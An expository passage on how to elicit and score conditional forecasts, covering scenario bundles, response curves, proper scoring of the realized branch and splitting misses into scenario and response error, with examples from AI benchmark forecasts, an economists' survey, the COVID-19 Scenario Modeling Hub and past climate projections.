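Some of the study's questions combined several conditions. One required that the world had spent $1 trillion on computing for machine learning, that experts thought it was difficult to make AI systems do what people intend, and that Congress was giving the problem little attention. The question was worth 10.19% of the maximum to experts worried about AI and 0.54% to the superforecasters. These figures don't show how much of the experts' reaction was due to the spending.

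A scenario bundle has the same strength and the same weakness. Forecasters consider a few whole futures, each with values for several drivers, and say how likely each is and what would happen in it. For the benchmark, the scenarios could be:

| Driver | Constrained | Trend | Surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 2× | 5× | 20× |
| The four firms' capex in 2027 | $600 billion | $900 billion | $1.2 trillion |
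| US law limiting the size of training runs | Yes | No | No |

Each forecaster would give 12 numbers. They would assign probabilities to three scenarios, adding up to 100%, then give a low, middle and high estimate of the best score in each scenario, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. People often find a coherent story easier to think about than an isolated threshold, and a scenario can combine drivers that tend to move together.

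The survey by Karger and colleagues has this structure, but AI capability is the condition and the economy is the outcome. Its scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030 in research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Under slow progress, AI systems can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, they can do almost all of those that take five days. Under rapid progress, they surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

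Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected answers from 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They had contacted 4,866 experts, so those who took part are a small and possibly unusual minority. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for some of this. The median forecasts of annual US economic growth were:

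| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' unconditional forecasts for the 2020s are almost identical, and their forecasts differ most for the 2040s under rapid progress. Economists also expected rapid progress to reduce the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 from 58.3% to 55.0%, and to raise the richest tenth's share of wealth from 75% to 80%. They considered these changes large but not unprecedented.

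To score a capability forecast, evaluators would have to reverse this design. Economists' median forecasts were that AI would use 2.3% of US electricity in 2030 under slow progress, 4.9% under moderate progress and 7.4% under rapid progress. Electricity use is an outcome in this survey, but someone forecasting capabilities would more naturally treat it as a driver, or as a rough measure of compute. The medians alone aren't enough to calculate the probability of each scenario from electricity use. That would require knowing how likely each level of use was in every scenario.

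Bundled scenarios are hard to resolve because reality may match parts of several. In the benchmark example, compute could grow 20× while capex fell to $600 billion. Karger and colleagues therefore asked participants which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match, and told them that progress might be slow in some areas and rapid in others. This makes the answers partly forecasts of the panel's decision. Evaluators of a benchmark forecast could avoid using a panel by letting compute alone determine the scenario, but they would then sometimes score a forecast for a scenario whose other details had turned out wrong.

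### What scenario forecasts show about disagreement

Karger and colleagues used the scenarios to find out whether economists disagree more about AI progress or about its effects. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a probability p and expects growth of r if it happens and s if it doesn't. His or her overall expected growth is

m = p × r + (1 − p) × s.

If all the economists' distributions are pooled into one, its variance has two parts: the average of each economist's own variance, which is individual uncertainty, and the variance of m from one economist to the next, which is disagreement. Disagreement about AI progress contributes roughly

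(average r − average s)² × variance of p,

and disagreement about growth within the scenarios contributes roughly the variance of m when everyone's p is set to the average. For growth to 2030, these two contributions are the 0.3% and 16.1% of the total variance mentioned earlier.

The published forecasts show why the 0.3% is so small. The median forecasts imply growth of about 3.3% under rapid progress and about 2.3% otherwise, a gap of one point. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of between 6.7% and 20%, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by 0.13 points. The pooled forecast has a much wider spread, from 0.73% at its 10th percentile to 4.56% at its 90th. If both spreads are roughly normal, disagreement about the probability of rapid progress accounts for about 0.4% of the variance, close to the published 0.3%.

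The main finding holds even though this calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. Karger and colleagues had to combine them because participants gave 10th and 90th percentiles only for rapid progress and for the unconditional forecast. As a result, disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate counts as disagreement about growth. The economists disagreed more about this, with the middle half giving slow progress a probability between 16.8% and 60%. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so the same rough method attributes less than 2% of the variance to this disagreement.

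Economists may also have imagined different things when they read the same description, and this objection is harder to answer. If one pictured AI slightly better than people at most tasks and another pictured AI far beyond them, their growth forecasts would differ because they assumed different AI progress, but the calculation would attribute the difference to economics. Karger and colleagues think the participants' written explanations show a broadly shared understanding, but acknowledge that this is an assumption. The 2050 forecasts have a further problem because the scenarios stop at 2030 and don't specify AI progress over the next twenty years. Scenarios based on measured compute would leave much less room for interpretation, although forecasters would still need to know what happens after the last measurement.

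### Response curves

A response curve states the outcome at several exact values of a driver. Here is the benchmark question in that form:

"Suppose the final training run of the model with the best score on 31 December 2027 used 3, 10 or 30 times as much compute as the run behind today's best score. For each case, give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of your forecast for the best score."

Hugo, a new forecaster, answers as follows, and also says how likely he thinks each level of compute is:

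| Growth in compute | Hugo's probability | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 50% | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| 10× | 40% | 50% | 58% | 66% |
| 30× | 10% | 52% | 62% | 72% |

Hugo's curve flattens. Going from 3× to 10× raises his median by eight points, but going from 10× to 30×, about the same distance on a logarithmic scale, raises it by only four. Evaluators need at least three values to see this. With only the first two rows, they would have had to assume a shape, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale would have put his median for 30× at about 65%, three points too high.

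The curve also gives a forecast for driver values that nobody asked about. If compute grows 6×, interpolation on the logarithmic scale gives a median of 54.6% and an 80% range of 47.5% to 61.8%. Interpolation between nearby values is reasonable but extrapolation is risky, so the values in the question should cover everything that forecasters think at all likely. Evaluators can first collect unconditional forecasts of compute growth, then use the group's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as the values.

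Evaluators can calculate the answers to a conditional pair from a curve, but they can't recover the curve from the pair. If Hugo's three distributions are normal, his chance of a score above 60% is 2% at 3×, 37% at 10× and 60% at 30×. If a pair's condition is "at least tenfold", his answers would be 2% for No and 42% for Yes, the average of 37% and 60% weighted by how likely he thinks each level is. If compute then grows 30×, evaluators using the pair would score him on 42%, even though his forecast for 30× was 60%.

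The extra detail requires nine numbers for one outcome and one driver, plus more for the driver's own distribution. A second driver with three values would bring the outcome forecasts to 27, which is too many for most people to make carefully. Forecasters may also give careful answers for the lowest and highest values and fill in the middle mechanically. Evaluators can present the values in random order and ask forecasters to explain in a sentence why the curve bends or doesn't.

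A forecaster with a model can publish the model instead. Whitfill and his co-authors' equation for time horizons takes a whole path of compute growth as input, so anyone can run it on a scenario that its authors never considered. It can also distinguish early compute growth from late growth, even if both paths end at the same level. A model takes much more work to produce than a survey answer, and its outputs may differ from the forecaster's all-things-considered beliefs. Forecasters should state any adjustments to the model's output in advance so that the score applies to their beliefs. A model that gives only single numbers also needs an added range before evaluators can apply the log score.

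### Check that the answers agree

Whatever the format, the unconditional forecast has to agree with the conditional ones. For a yes/no outcome the simplest check is that it lies between them. On Metaculus's numbers, the overall probability that Alphabet would fall below $1 trillion had to be between 44% and 56%. Anyone who put it at 46% was implying a probability for Bing's success of

(46 − 44) / (56 − 44) = 17%,

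which could be compared with the forecast on the Bing question itself. When the forecasts come from a crowd, a mismatch may mean only that different people answered the different questions, so this check works best on one person's answers.

McCaslin and colleagues asked only for the probability of extinction if an event happened. The probability for the other branch then follows:

P(U given not c) = (P(U) − P(U given c) × P(c)) / (1 − P(c)).

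The formula's result has to be between 0 and 1. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the benchmark score passes 60%, a 60% chance that compute grows tenfold, and an 80% chance that the score passes 60% if compute does grow tenfold, the formula gives a −20% chance of passing 60% if it doesn't. These answers are inconsistent because they imply a 48% chance of both events happening, which is more than the 40% chance of passing 60% at all. McCaslin and colleagues often saw this error, known as the conjunction fallacy, in first answers, so their survey software checked for it and prompted forecasters to revise. They had little need to check the upper limit because extinction is so improbable, but evaluators of benchmark forecasts do need to check it. Answers of 70%, 60% and 30% to the same three questions imply a 130% chance of passing 60% if compute doesn't grow tenfold.

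For numerical outcomes, conditional and unconditional forecasts must have consistent spreads as well as consistent averages. Suppose an economist's unconditional growth forecast has a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and their forecast under rapid AI progress has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, the forecast for all other cases must have a mean of 2.2% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which is oddly precise but possible. If the chance is 20%, the variance for the other cases would be negative, so no distribution fits. The economist has either given too narrow an unconditional range or overstated the chance or the effect of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues found this inconsistency, mentioned earlier, in some economists' answers.

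Medians need more care because, unlike means, they don't average exactly. Hugo's three medians have a weighted average of 54.4%. To find his true unconditional median, evaluators have to add up the three distributions,

F(x) = 0.5 × F₃(x) + 0.4 × F₁₀(x) + 0.1 × F₃₀(x),

where F₃(x) is the probability that he gives to a score of x or less if compute grows 3×, and likewise for the others. F(x) reaches one half at about 53.6%. The gap can be larger when distributions are lopsided. The economists' median forecasts for the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 were 8.0%, 12.9% and 24.2% in the three scenarios, which average 12.6% when weighted by the scenarios' mean probabilities. Their median unconditional forecast was only 10.1%. Some of the economists may have been inconsistent, but group medians can differ by this much even if nobody is.

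The same sum gives Hugo a 22% chance of a score above 60%. If he had separately said 40%, evaluators should show him both figures and let him decide which to change. Changing one for him would mean scoring a forecast he never made. Karger and colleagues likewise contacted participants whose answers had failed a check, and the revisions made little difference to the group results. When participants didn't respond, the researchers removed forecasts that failed some checks and kept those that failed others. Evaluators should decide which failures lead to removal before they see whose forecasts are affected.

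Sometimes people change their minds about the outcome itself. McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters for a probability of extinction under each of 16 combinations of events, and showed each person the overall probability that their answers implied. Seven took part, and two of them had substantially raised their probability of extinction since the main survey at least seven months earlier, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers couldn't tell whether news about AI or thinking through the combinations had caused the change. Evaluators can separate these explanations by collecting the unconditional forecast both before and after the conditional questions, in one sitting, and keeping both answers.

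## Score the branch that happened

Once a driver's value is known, evaluators score only the forecast for the branch that occurred. Metaculus adopted this rule for its conditional pairs. In the earlier example, suppose Bing falls short of 5% and Alphabet then drops below $1 trillion. The crowd gave that drop a 44% chance if Bing fell short, so its Brier penalty would be (0.44 − 1)² = 0.31. Its 56% forecast for the other branch would go unscored.

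People who know that half their answers will go ungraded still can't gain by misreporting them, and the proof takes two lines. Write H for the condition, p for the probability that a forecaster reports for outcome Y in case H happens, and S(p, Y) for the penalty under a proper scoring rule. Someone who pays S(p, Y) if H happens, and nothing otherwise, expects to pay

P(H) × E[S(p, Y) given H].

P(H) doesn't depend on p, so the best report minimises the other factor. Because S is proper, that report is P(Y given H).

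The same argument applies to the other branch. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, call the result trivial. Scoring only the branch that happened goes back at least to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1974 multiplied a squared-error penalty by 1 if the condition held and by 0 if it didn't.

The proof assumes that forecasters know their forecasts are conditional on H. Suppose evaluators ask for unconditional forecasts but score them only if compute grows tenfold. Dev, whose unconditional forecast is 40%, would do best to report his 80% forecast for the tenfold branch instead, because he is scored only in that case.

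Selecting forecasts by their outcome is worse, because if evaluators look back only at forecasts of breakthroughs that happened, forecasters score best by always reporting 100%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows more generally that a proper scoring rule becomes improper when evaluators multiply it by a weight that varies with the outcome. A review of AI forecasts that starts from a list of surprising advances has this defect even if it uses a proper scoring rule.

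### Where the incentives weaken or fail

Honest answers are always optimal under the two-line proof, but the expected penalty for misreporting is small on an unlikely branch. With the Brier score, someone who believes q and reports p loses P(H) × (p − q)² in expectation, where P(H) is the probability that the branch happens. If Dev gives tenfold growth a 20% chance and reports 50% for that branch when he believes 80%, he loses 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. If he gave tenfold growth only a 2% chance, he would lose 0.0018, which is unlikely to motivate anyone to spend another ten minutes on the forecast.

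Evaluators can multiply the penalty on each branch by a weight of 1/P(H), which makes the expected weighted penalty for a given error the same on every branch, however unlikely. The weight needn't be accurate, because the proof holds for any constant, but it mustn't come from the forecaster's own answers. Large weights make scores noisier. A branch with a 2% chance would have a weight of 50, so one result there could outweigh several years of ordinary ones. Capping the weight at perhaps 5 seems a reasonable compromise.

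Contests are a more serious problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to the better score. The first thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimate to 80%. People do this in real contests. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

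Witkowski and colleagues propose fixing this with a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. With two forecasters and the Brier score, each forecaster's chance of winning is one half plus half the amount by which the rival's penalty exceeds their own. If the event happens, the honest 80% forecaster has a 48.5% chance and the 90% forecaster 51.5%. Forecasters then do best by reporting what they believe, though a single event barely favours the better forecaster. With many events, organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. This version assumes that news about one event wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the others, which is implausible for a set of AI benchmarks that all depend on the same compute. Publishing everyone's scores without giving a prize for rank is simpler.

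Forecasters can also improve an average score by choosing which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that someone with an average Brier penalty of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. In a conditional pair, this would mean answering the easy branch and leaving the other blank, so evaluators should require both and compare people only on questions that all of them answered. Evaluators should also check the platform's whole scoring system, because Sempere and Lawsen prove that Good Judgment Open's system at the time was improper even though it was built on the Brier score.

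The proof fails if forecasters can influence H. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, adapt an example that applies to a funder choosing between two research programmes. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%, and the funder backs whichever one the forecaster rates higher. An honest forecaster gets the first programme funded and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the first a 20% chance gets the second funded and expects a penalty of 0.19, because only the accurate 25% forecast is scored.

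Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule is proper for every way forecasts might influence the condition. The forecaster in their example wants only a good score, but some experts also care about the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses this problem. For example, an employee of an AI company who opposes a limit on training runs could predict terrible results if the limit passes. If the prediction helps defeat the limit, it is never scored.

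There is little risk that the forecasts will influence compute or capital expenditure, since a survey of outsiders will hardly change how many chips a company buys. For regulation, evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping the forecasts sealed until the decision is made and excluding people involved in making it.

### One score for the driver, another for the response

The probability that H and Y both happen is the probability of H multiplied by the probability of Y given H. Taking logarithms gives

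log p(H, Y) = log p(H) + log p(Y given H).

With the signs reversed, these are log penalties. The one on the left is for everything that happened. The two on the right are a score for the scenario, which measures how well the forecaster predicted the driver, and a score for the response.

Take two forecasters, A and B, and suppose that H and Y both occur:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
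| P(H) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| P(Y given H) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P(Y given not H) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| P(Y), unconditional | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Log penalty for H (driver) | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Log penalty for Y given H (response) | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Log penalty for H and Y together | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| Log penalty for Y alone | 0.80 | 0.76 |

(Some authors leave the signs as they are, so that B scores −0.36 on the driver and A −1.20, and higher is better.)

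The two score nearly the same on the unconditional question, with B slightly ahead. B did much better on the driver, having given H a 70% chance, but A did much better on the response. On this evidence, B's forecasts are more useful for estimating next year's compute, and A's are more useful once the compute budget is known.

The unconditional penalty for Y is not the sum of the driver and response penalties. For A the sum is 1.43 and the unconditional penalty 0.80. Of A's 45% for Y, 24 points came from the path through H and 21 from the path without it. The unconditional score gives credit for both, though the second path didn't happen. The exact relation is

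−log p(Y) = −log p(H) − log p(Y given H) + log p(H given Y).

The last term is −0.63 for A and −0.29 for B, so evaluators need the conditional forecast itself to compute the response score. They can't just subtract the driver score from the unconditional score. For A, that would give 0.80 − 1.20 = −0.40, and a log penalty on a yes/no question can't be negative.

One resolved case is weak evidence about which forecaster is better. A's probability for Y given H was 1.6 times B's, so someone who began by thinking the two response functions equally likely to be right should now give A's about a 62% chance. B's probability for H was 2.3 times A's, which would raise an even chance that B's driver forecast is right to 70%. If B's 50% for Y given H were exactly right, A would still score better on the response half the time. A later section calculates how many scored branches would give stronger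 evidence. The forecasts for Y without H, 30% and 40%, remain untested.

The identity extends to any number of drivers. In Dev's tree from the previous section, capex plans have a 50% chance of passing $1 trillion, compute then has a 30% chance of growing tenfold, and the benchmark score then has an 80% chance of passing 60%. If all three happen, his penalties are 0.69, 1.20 and 0.22. If he had forecast compute first and then capex given compute, the driver penalties would have been 1.61 and 0.29. The driver penalties total 1.90 in either order, and the response penalty is unchanged. But the split between the drivers depends on their order, so evaluators should fix the order beforehand.

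This additivity is the main reason to prefer the log score here. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that the log score is the same whether someone forecasts two events one after the other or jointly. The Brier score lacks this property, so a Brier penalty for the driver plus one for the branch that happened won't equal the Brier score for the joint forecast. Evaluators can still add the two penalties, because a sum of proper scores for separate parts of a forecast is itself proper, according to *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014). A's total would be 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53 and B's would be 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.

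Logarithmic scoring rules have a related advantage in prediction markets that use a scoring rule to set prices. Suppose a trader knows how capabilities respond to compute but has no idea how much compute there will be. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that logarithmic rules are the only ones that let such a trader bet on Y given H without shifting the market's probability of H.

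### When nobody forecast the value that occurred

A yes/no condition always selects a branch. If forecasters instead answered for several values of a driver, the realized value will usually fall between them. Hugo, whose response curve appeared in the previous section, gave medians of 50%, 58% and 62% for compute growth of 3×, 10× and 30×. Suppose compute grows 6× and the best score is 60%. His CRPS, the penalty for numerical forecasts, depends on what the evaluators do next:

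| Treatment of 6× growth | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Interpolate his percentiles on a logarithmic scale (median 54.6%) | 3.2 points |
| Use the nearest scenario on a logarithmic scale, 10× (median 58%) | 1.7 points |
| Use the nearest scenario on an ordinary scale, 3× (median 50%) | 7.4 points |
| Score both scenarios and average the penalties by closeness | 4.1 points |
| Mix the two distributions by closeness and score the mixture | 3.4 points |

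The closeness weights, measured on a logarithmic scale, are 58% for 10× and 42% for 3×. The nearest-scenario rule is the least stable, because 6 is closer to 3 on an ordinary scale but closer to 10 on a logarithmic one, and the choice of scale alone changes Hugo's penalty by a factor of more than four. Averaging the penalties is more stable, but it penalizes him partly for his 3× forecast, which he never meant to apply to 6× growth. Mixing the distributions treats him as unsure whether compute grew 3× or 10×, when everyone knows it grew 6×. The mixture is therefore too wide, and it can have two peaks if the curve is steep.

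Interpolation is the best choice if the driver is a single quantity and the elicited values are reasonably close together. It assumes that the curve is straight between those values, and forecasters who know the rule have a reason to adjust their answers. Suppose a forecaster thinks that compute will probably grow about 6× and that the median there is 57%, above the straight line. The forecaster can improve their expected score by raising their honest answers for 3× and 10×. Evaluators can prevent this by showing forecasters the interpolated curve and letting them add a point where it looks wrong.

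The nearest-scenario rule has a similar effect. On a logarithmic scale, Hugo's answer for 10× would determine his score for any growth between 5.5× and 17.3×. His best report would therefore be an average over that whole range rather than his forecast for growth of exactly 10×.

Evaluators often can't interpolate between scenario bundles. For example, compute might grow 20× while capex falls, a combination that doesn't lie between any of the scenarios forecasters considered. Evaluators then have to choose the nearest scenario, so they need to decide beforehand how to weigh a mismatch in one driver against a match in another. If the realized value is outside the elicited range, they can either score the end of the curve and label the result as extrapolation, or void the question.

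### The COVID-19 scenario hub

Epidemiologists have tried nearest-scenario scoring on a large scale. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) assesses a project that asked several modelling teams for projections under the same stated assumptions. From February 2021 to November 2022, the hub ran 16 rounds and released projections from 14. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the states and the whole country over 12 to 52 weeks. They made nearly 1.8 million projections in total, each with 23 percentiles.

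Each round had four scenarios. In every round but the first, the scenarios combined a high and a low assumption about each of two drivers, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread. The organisers wanted the true value to fall between the high and low assumptions. They could later check 19 of the 28 assumptions about drivers, and 14 of those met this aim. They had no suitable data to check the other nine, such as how far people would comply with distancing and similar measures. In the rounds that specified vaccine uptake month by month, actual uptake fell inside the range in 55% of weeks.

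New variants were a bigger problem for the scenarios than wrong vaccine assumptions. In half of the released rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection period. Howerton and colleagues removed all weeks after such a variant passed half of US infections, 79 weeks out of 400. For the remaining weeks, they picked the scenario closest to the realized vaccine coverage and variant characteristics, or weighted two scenarios equally if the data couldn't distinguish between them. This left 31% of all scenario-week combinations.

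They chose which weeks to remove by the prevalence of the variant, which is a driver. If they had removed the weeks with surprisingly high hospital admissions, they would have been selecting by the outcome. An AI evaluation could have a similar rule, such as voiding a question about pretraining compute if developers begin to spend most of their training compute on another stage. The rule would have to be written down before anyone forecasts, or it would become an excuse for any miss.

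Howerton and colleagues then scored the projections with the weighted interval score, a close relative of the CRPS that evaluators can calculate from percentiles. It adds a penalty for the width of each stated range to a penalty for results that fall outside it. The hub's combined projection did considerably better than its individual members. Its 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the median model. Its average penalty relative to two alternatives was:

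| Outcome | Compared with assuming no change | Compared with forecasts made four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 |

Figures below 1 favour the hub. The four-week forecasts were unsurprisingly better, since they used much more recent data for most of the period. But the hub's teams could make up to four forecasts for each week, and the evaluators kept the one whose assumptions turned out closest, while ordinary forecasters also had to guess the drivers. Any comparison of conditional with unconditional AI forecasts will be biased towards the conditional ones in the same way.

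The scenarios with assumptions closest to reality also gave the best projections in 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. Random choice would have succeeded very roughly three times in eight, because one of the four scenarios was closest in seven rounds and two were in the other seven. So choosing the closest scenario helped, but quite often a scenario with worse assumptions gave a better projection. In those cases, errors in the driver and in the response had probably cancelled out, as Chloe's did in the benchmark contest.

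For the Delta variant, the scenarios bracketed most later estimates of how easily it spread, but the projections missed both the timing and the size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. Neither was a stated driver, so both count as response error. For the first Omicron wave, the scenarios bracketed the later estimates for every assumption, and the hub's projections of cases and hospital admissions were more accurate than even the four-week forecasts.

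The evaluation classes each scenario as close or not, without measuring how close. A vaccine assumption that was off by one percentage point could count the same as one that was off by ten, as long as each was the best available. Some of the apparent response error is therefore leftover scenario error. Howerton and colleagues suggest that re-running the models with the observed inputs might be better, and the next section does this for AI.

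### When the driver's value is itself uncertain

The hub could look up vaccine coverage, but evaluators may know training compute only as a range, or have only a rough probability that it passed a threshold. They should then score a wider forecast instead of the exact conditional one, so that forecasters aren't penalized for imprecise measurements.

Return to forecasters A and B, and suppose that Y has happened but that the evidence gives only a 75% chance that H did. The evaluators can combine each person's two branches in that proportion. A's response forecast becomes

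0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675,

and B's becomes 0.475. The log penalties are 0.39 and 0.74, so A is still ahead on the response, but by 0.35 where the lead was 0.47. B would overtake A only if the chance that H happened were below 25%.

Scoring both branches and averaging the penalties distorts the forecaster's incentives. If the evidence is so poor that the evaluators always say 50%, each branch counts half whatever happened. The forecaster's best answer for both branches is then their overall probability of Y, so the pair no longer shows how they think Y depends on compute. Combining the forecasts before scoring them avoids this. Honest answers then have the best expected score, provided that the 75% is a fair estimate and comes only from evidence about compute. If evaluators infer the compute from the model's benchmark results, they have used the outcome to choose the branch.

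Averaging is the right method for the driver forecast itself, because nothing has to be combined first. A's penalty is 0.75 × 1.20 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.99, and B's is 0.57. These scores no longer add up exactly to a joint log score, because nobody knows for certain which joint event occurred.

The same approach works for a response curve. If the evaluators think compute was equally likely to have grown 3×, 6× or 10×, they can mix Hugo's three distributions with equal weights. The mixture has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 5.6 for his forecast at exactly 6×, and its CRPS for a result of 60% is 3.6 points, compared with 3.2. His CRPS would be 7.4 points if compute had grown 3× and 1.7 if it had grown 10×, and evaluators should publish that range beside the 3.6. If they can't assign probabilities to the possible values, they can publish only the range.

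## Put the realized inputs into the forecaster's model

Some forecasters publish a formula or a program that turns driver values into a forecast. Evaluators can rerun it with the driver values that actually occurred, a step known as *input substitution*. They then don't need to look for the scenario closest to reality, which is what they did for the COVID-19 hub.

For a forecast that is a single number, this divides the miss exactly. Write f for the forecaster's response function, x for the driver and y for the outcome. Then

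y − f(x_assumed) = [f(x_realized) − f(x_assumed)] + [y − f(x_realized)].

The left side is the whole miss, the first bracket is the scenario error, and the second is the response error. The equation holds for any f because the two f(x_realized) terms cancel.

Suppose a forecaster, Ines, expects training compute to double twice over some period. She thinks each doubling of compute brings 1.5 doublings of capability, measured by METR's time horizon, so she forecasts 3 doublings. Compute in fact doubles 4 times and the time horizon 7 times. With 4 doublings of compute her model gives 6, so

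7 − 3 = (6 − 3) + (7 − 6) = 3 + 1.

Of the 4 doublings she missed, 3 are scenario error and 1 is response error.

Which error is larger depends on the scale. Ines forecast that the time horizon would grow 8-fold, her model gives 64-fold with the realized compute, and the actual growth was 128-fold. In ordinary units the scenario error is 56 and the response error is 64, so the response error is larger, whereas in doublings the scenario error is 3 and the response error is 1. Doublings are the better unit for quantities that grow exponentially, but evaluators should choose the scale before they know whom it favours.

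They should also publish both parts with their signs. In the benchmark contest, Chloe's model would have given 80% with the right compute growth, while the actual score was 60%. Her scenario error is +20 points and her response error is −20. These add up to zero because her forecast was exactly right, so the parts can't be expressed as percentages of her total error.

### The order of the steps

Evaluators could instead correct Ines's response first and her compute second. Capability doubled 7 times over 4 doublings of compute, or 1.75 times for each. At that rate, the 2 doublings of compute she assumed would give 3.5 doublings of capability. Correcting the response therefore moves her forecast from 3 to 3.5, and correcting the compute then moves it from 3.5 to 7.

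| Order | Scenario error | Response error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 3 | 1 |
| Response first | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 3.25 | 0.75 |

The half doubling that changes columns is the product of her two mistakes. She didn't foresee 2 doublings of compute, and each brought 0.25 more doublings of capability than she thought. This part of the miss wouldn't exist if she had made only one of the mistakes, so it belongs no more to one than to the other. It is counted under whichever mistake is corrected second.

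The Shapley method averages over every possible order, which gives the last row of the table. There are six orders with two drivers and a response, and 24 with three drivers and a response.

Averaging removes the need to choose an order, but it requires an estimate of what capability would have been if compute had doubled only twice, which nobody observed. The figure of 3.5 assumes that every doubling of compute had the same effect. Suppose the first two doublings instead brought 2.5 doublings of capability and the last two brought 4.5. Correcting the response first then gives a scenario error of 4.5 and a response error of −0.5, which means Ines would have been slightly too optimistic about what two doublings of compute could do.

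Correcting the drivers first requires only the forecaster's model, the realized inputs and the outcome. It also tests every forecaster's response at the same driver value, whereas the other order tests each one at the value that forecaster assumed. It is therefore the better default for ranking forecasters. The Shapley average is more useful for explaining one large miss, if independent evidence is available about the shape of the real response.

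### Seventeen climate projections

Climate science has a long record of forecasts on which to test this method. A projection of global warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people will emit and on how the climate will respond, and physicists aren't expected to be good at predicting emissions. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues therefore assessed 17 projections in two ways in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). The oldest projection dates from 1970 and the most recent from the 2001 report of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

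The driver here is *radiative forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences, in watts per square metre. Hausfather and his co-authors compared projected with observed warming over time, and then compared the warming per unit of forcing. They expressed the second quantity as an implied transient climate response, or implied TCR:

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF,

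where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. They estimated ΔT/ΔF as the slope of a regression of temperature on forcing. If a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts of extra forcing, its implied TCR would be 1.85°C. If the world then warmed by 0.45°C on 0.9 watts, the observed value would also be 1.85°C, and the whole of the overshoot would come from the forcing.

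This is a shortcut for input substitution because it avoids rerunning a fifty-year-old model. If warming is proportional to forcing, the slope alone determines what the model would have projected for any other forcing. Hausfather and colleagues cite physical reasons to expect a nearly linear relationship, as long as forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean stays at about the same temperature. They left volcanic eruptions out of ΔF because a sudden change in forcing doesn't produce an equally sudden change in temperature.

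On warming over time, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little. On implied TCR, 14 were consistent, as five more projections became consistent and one no longer was.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than projecting no change. Some of the scores moved a long way:

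| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, implied TCR |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

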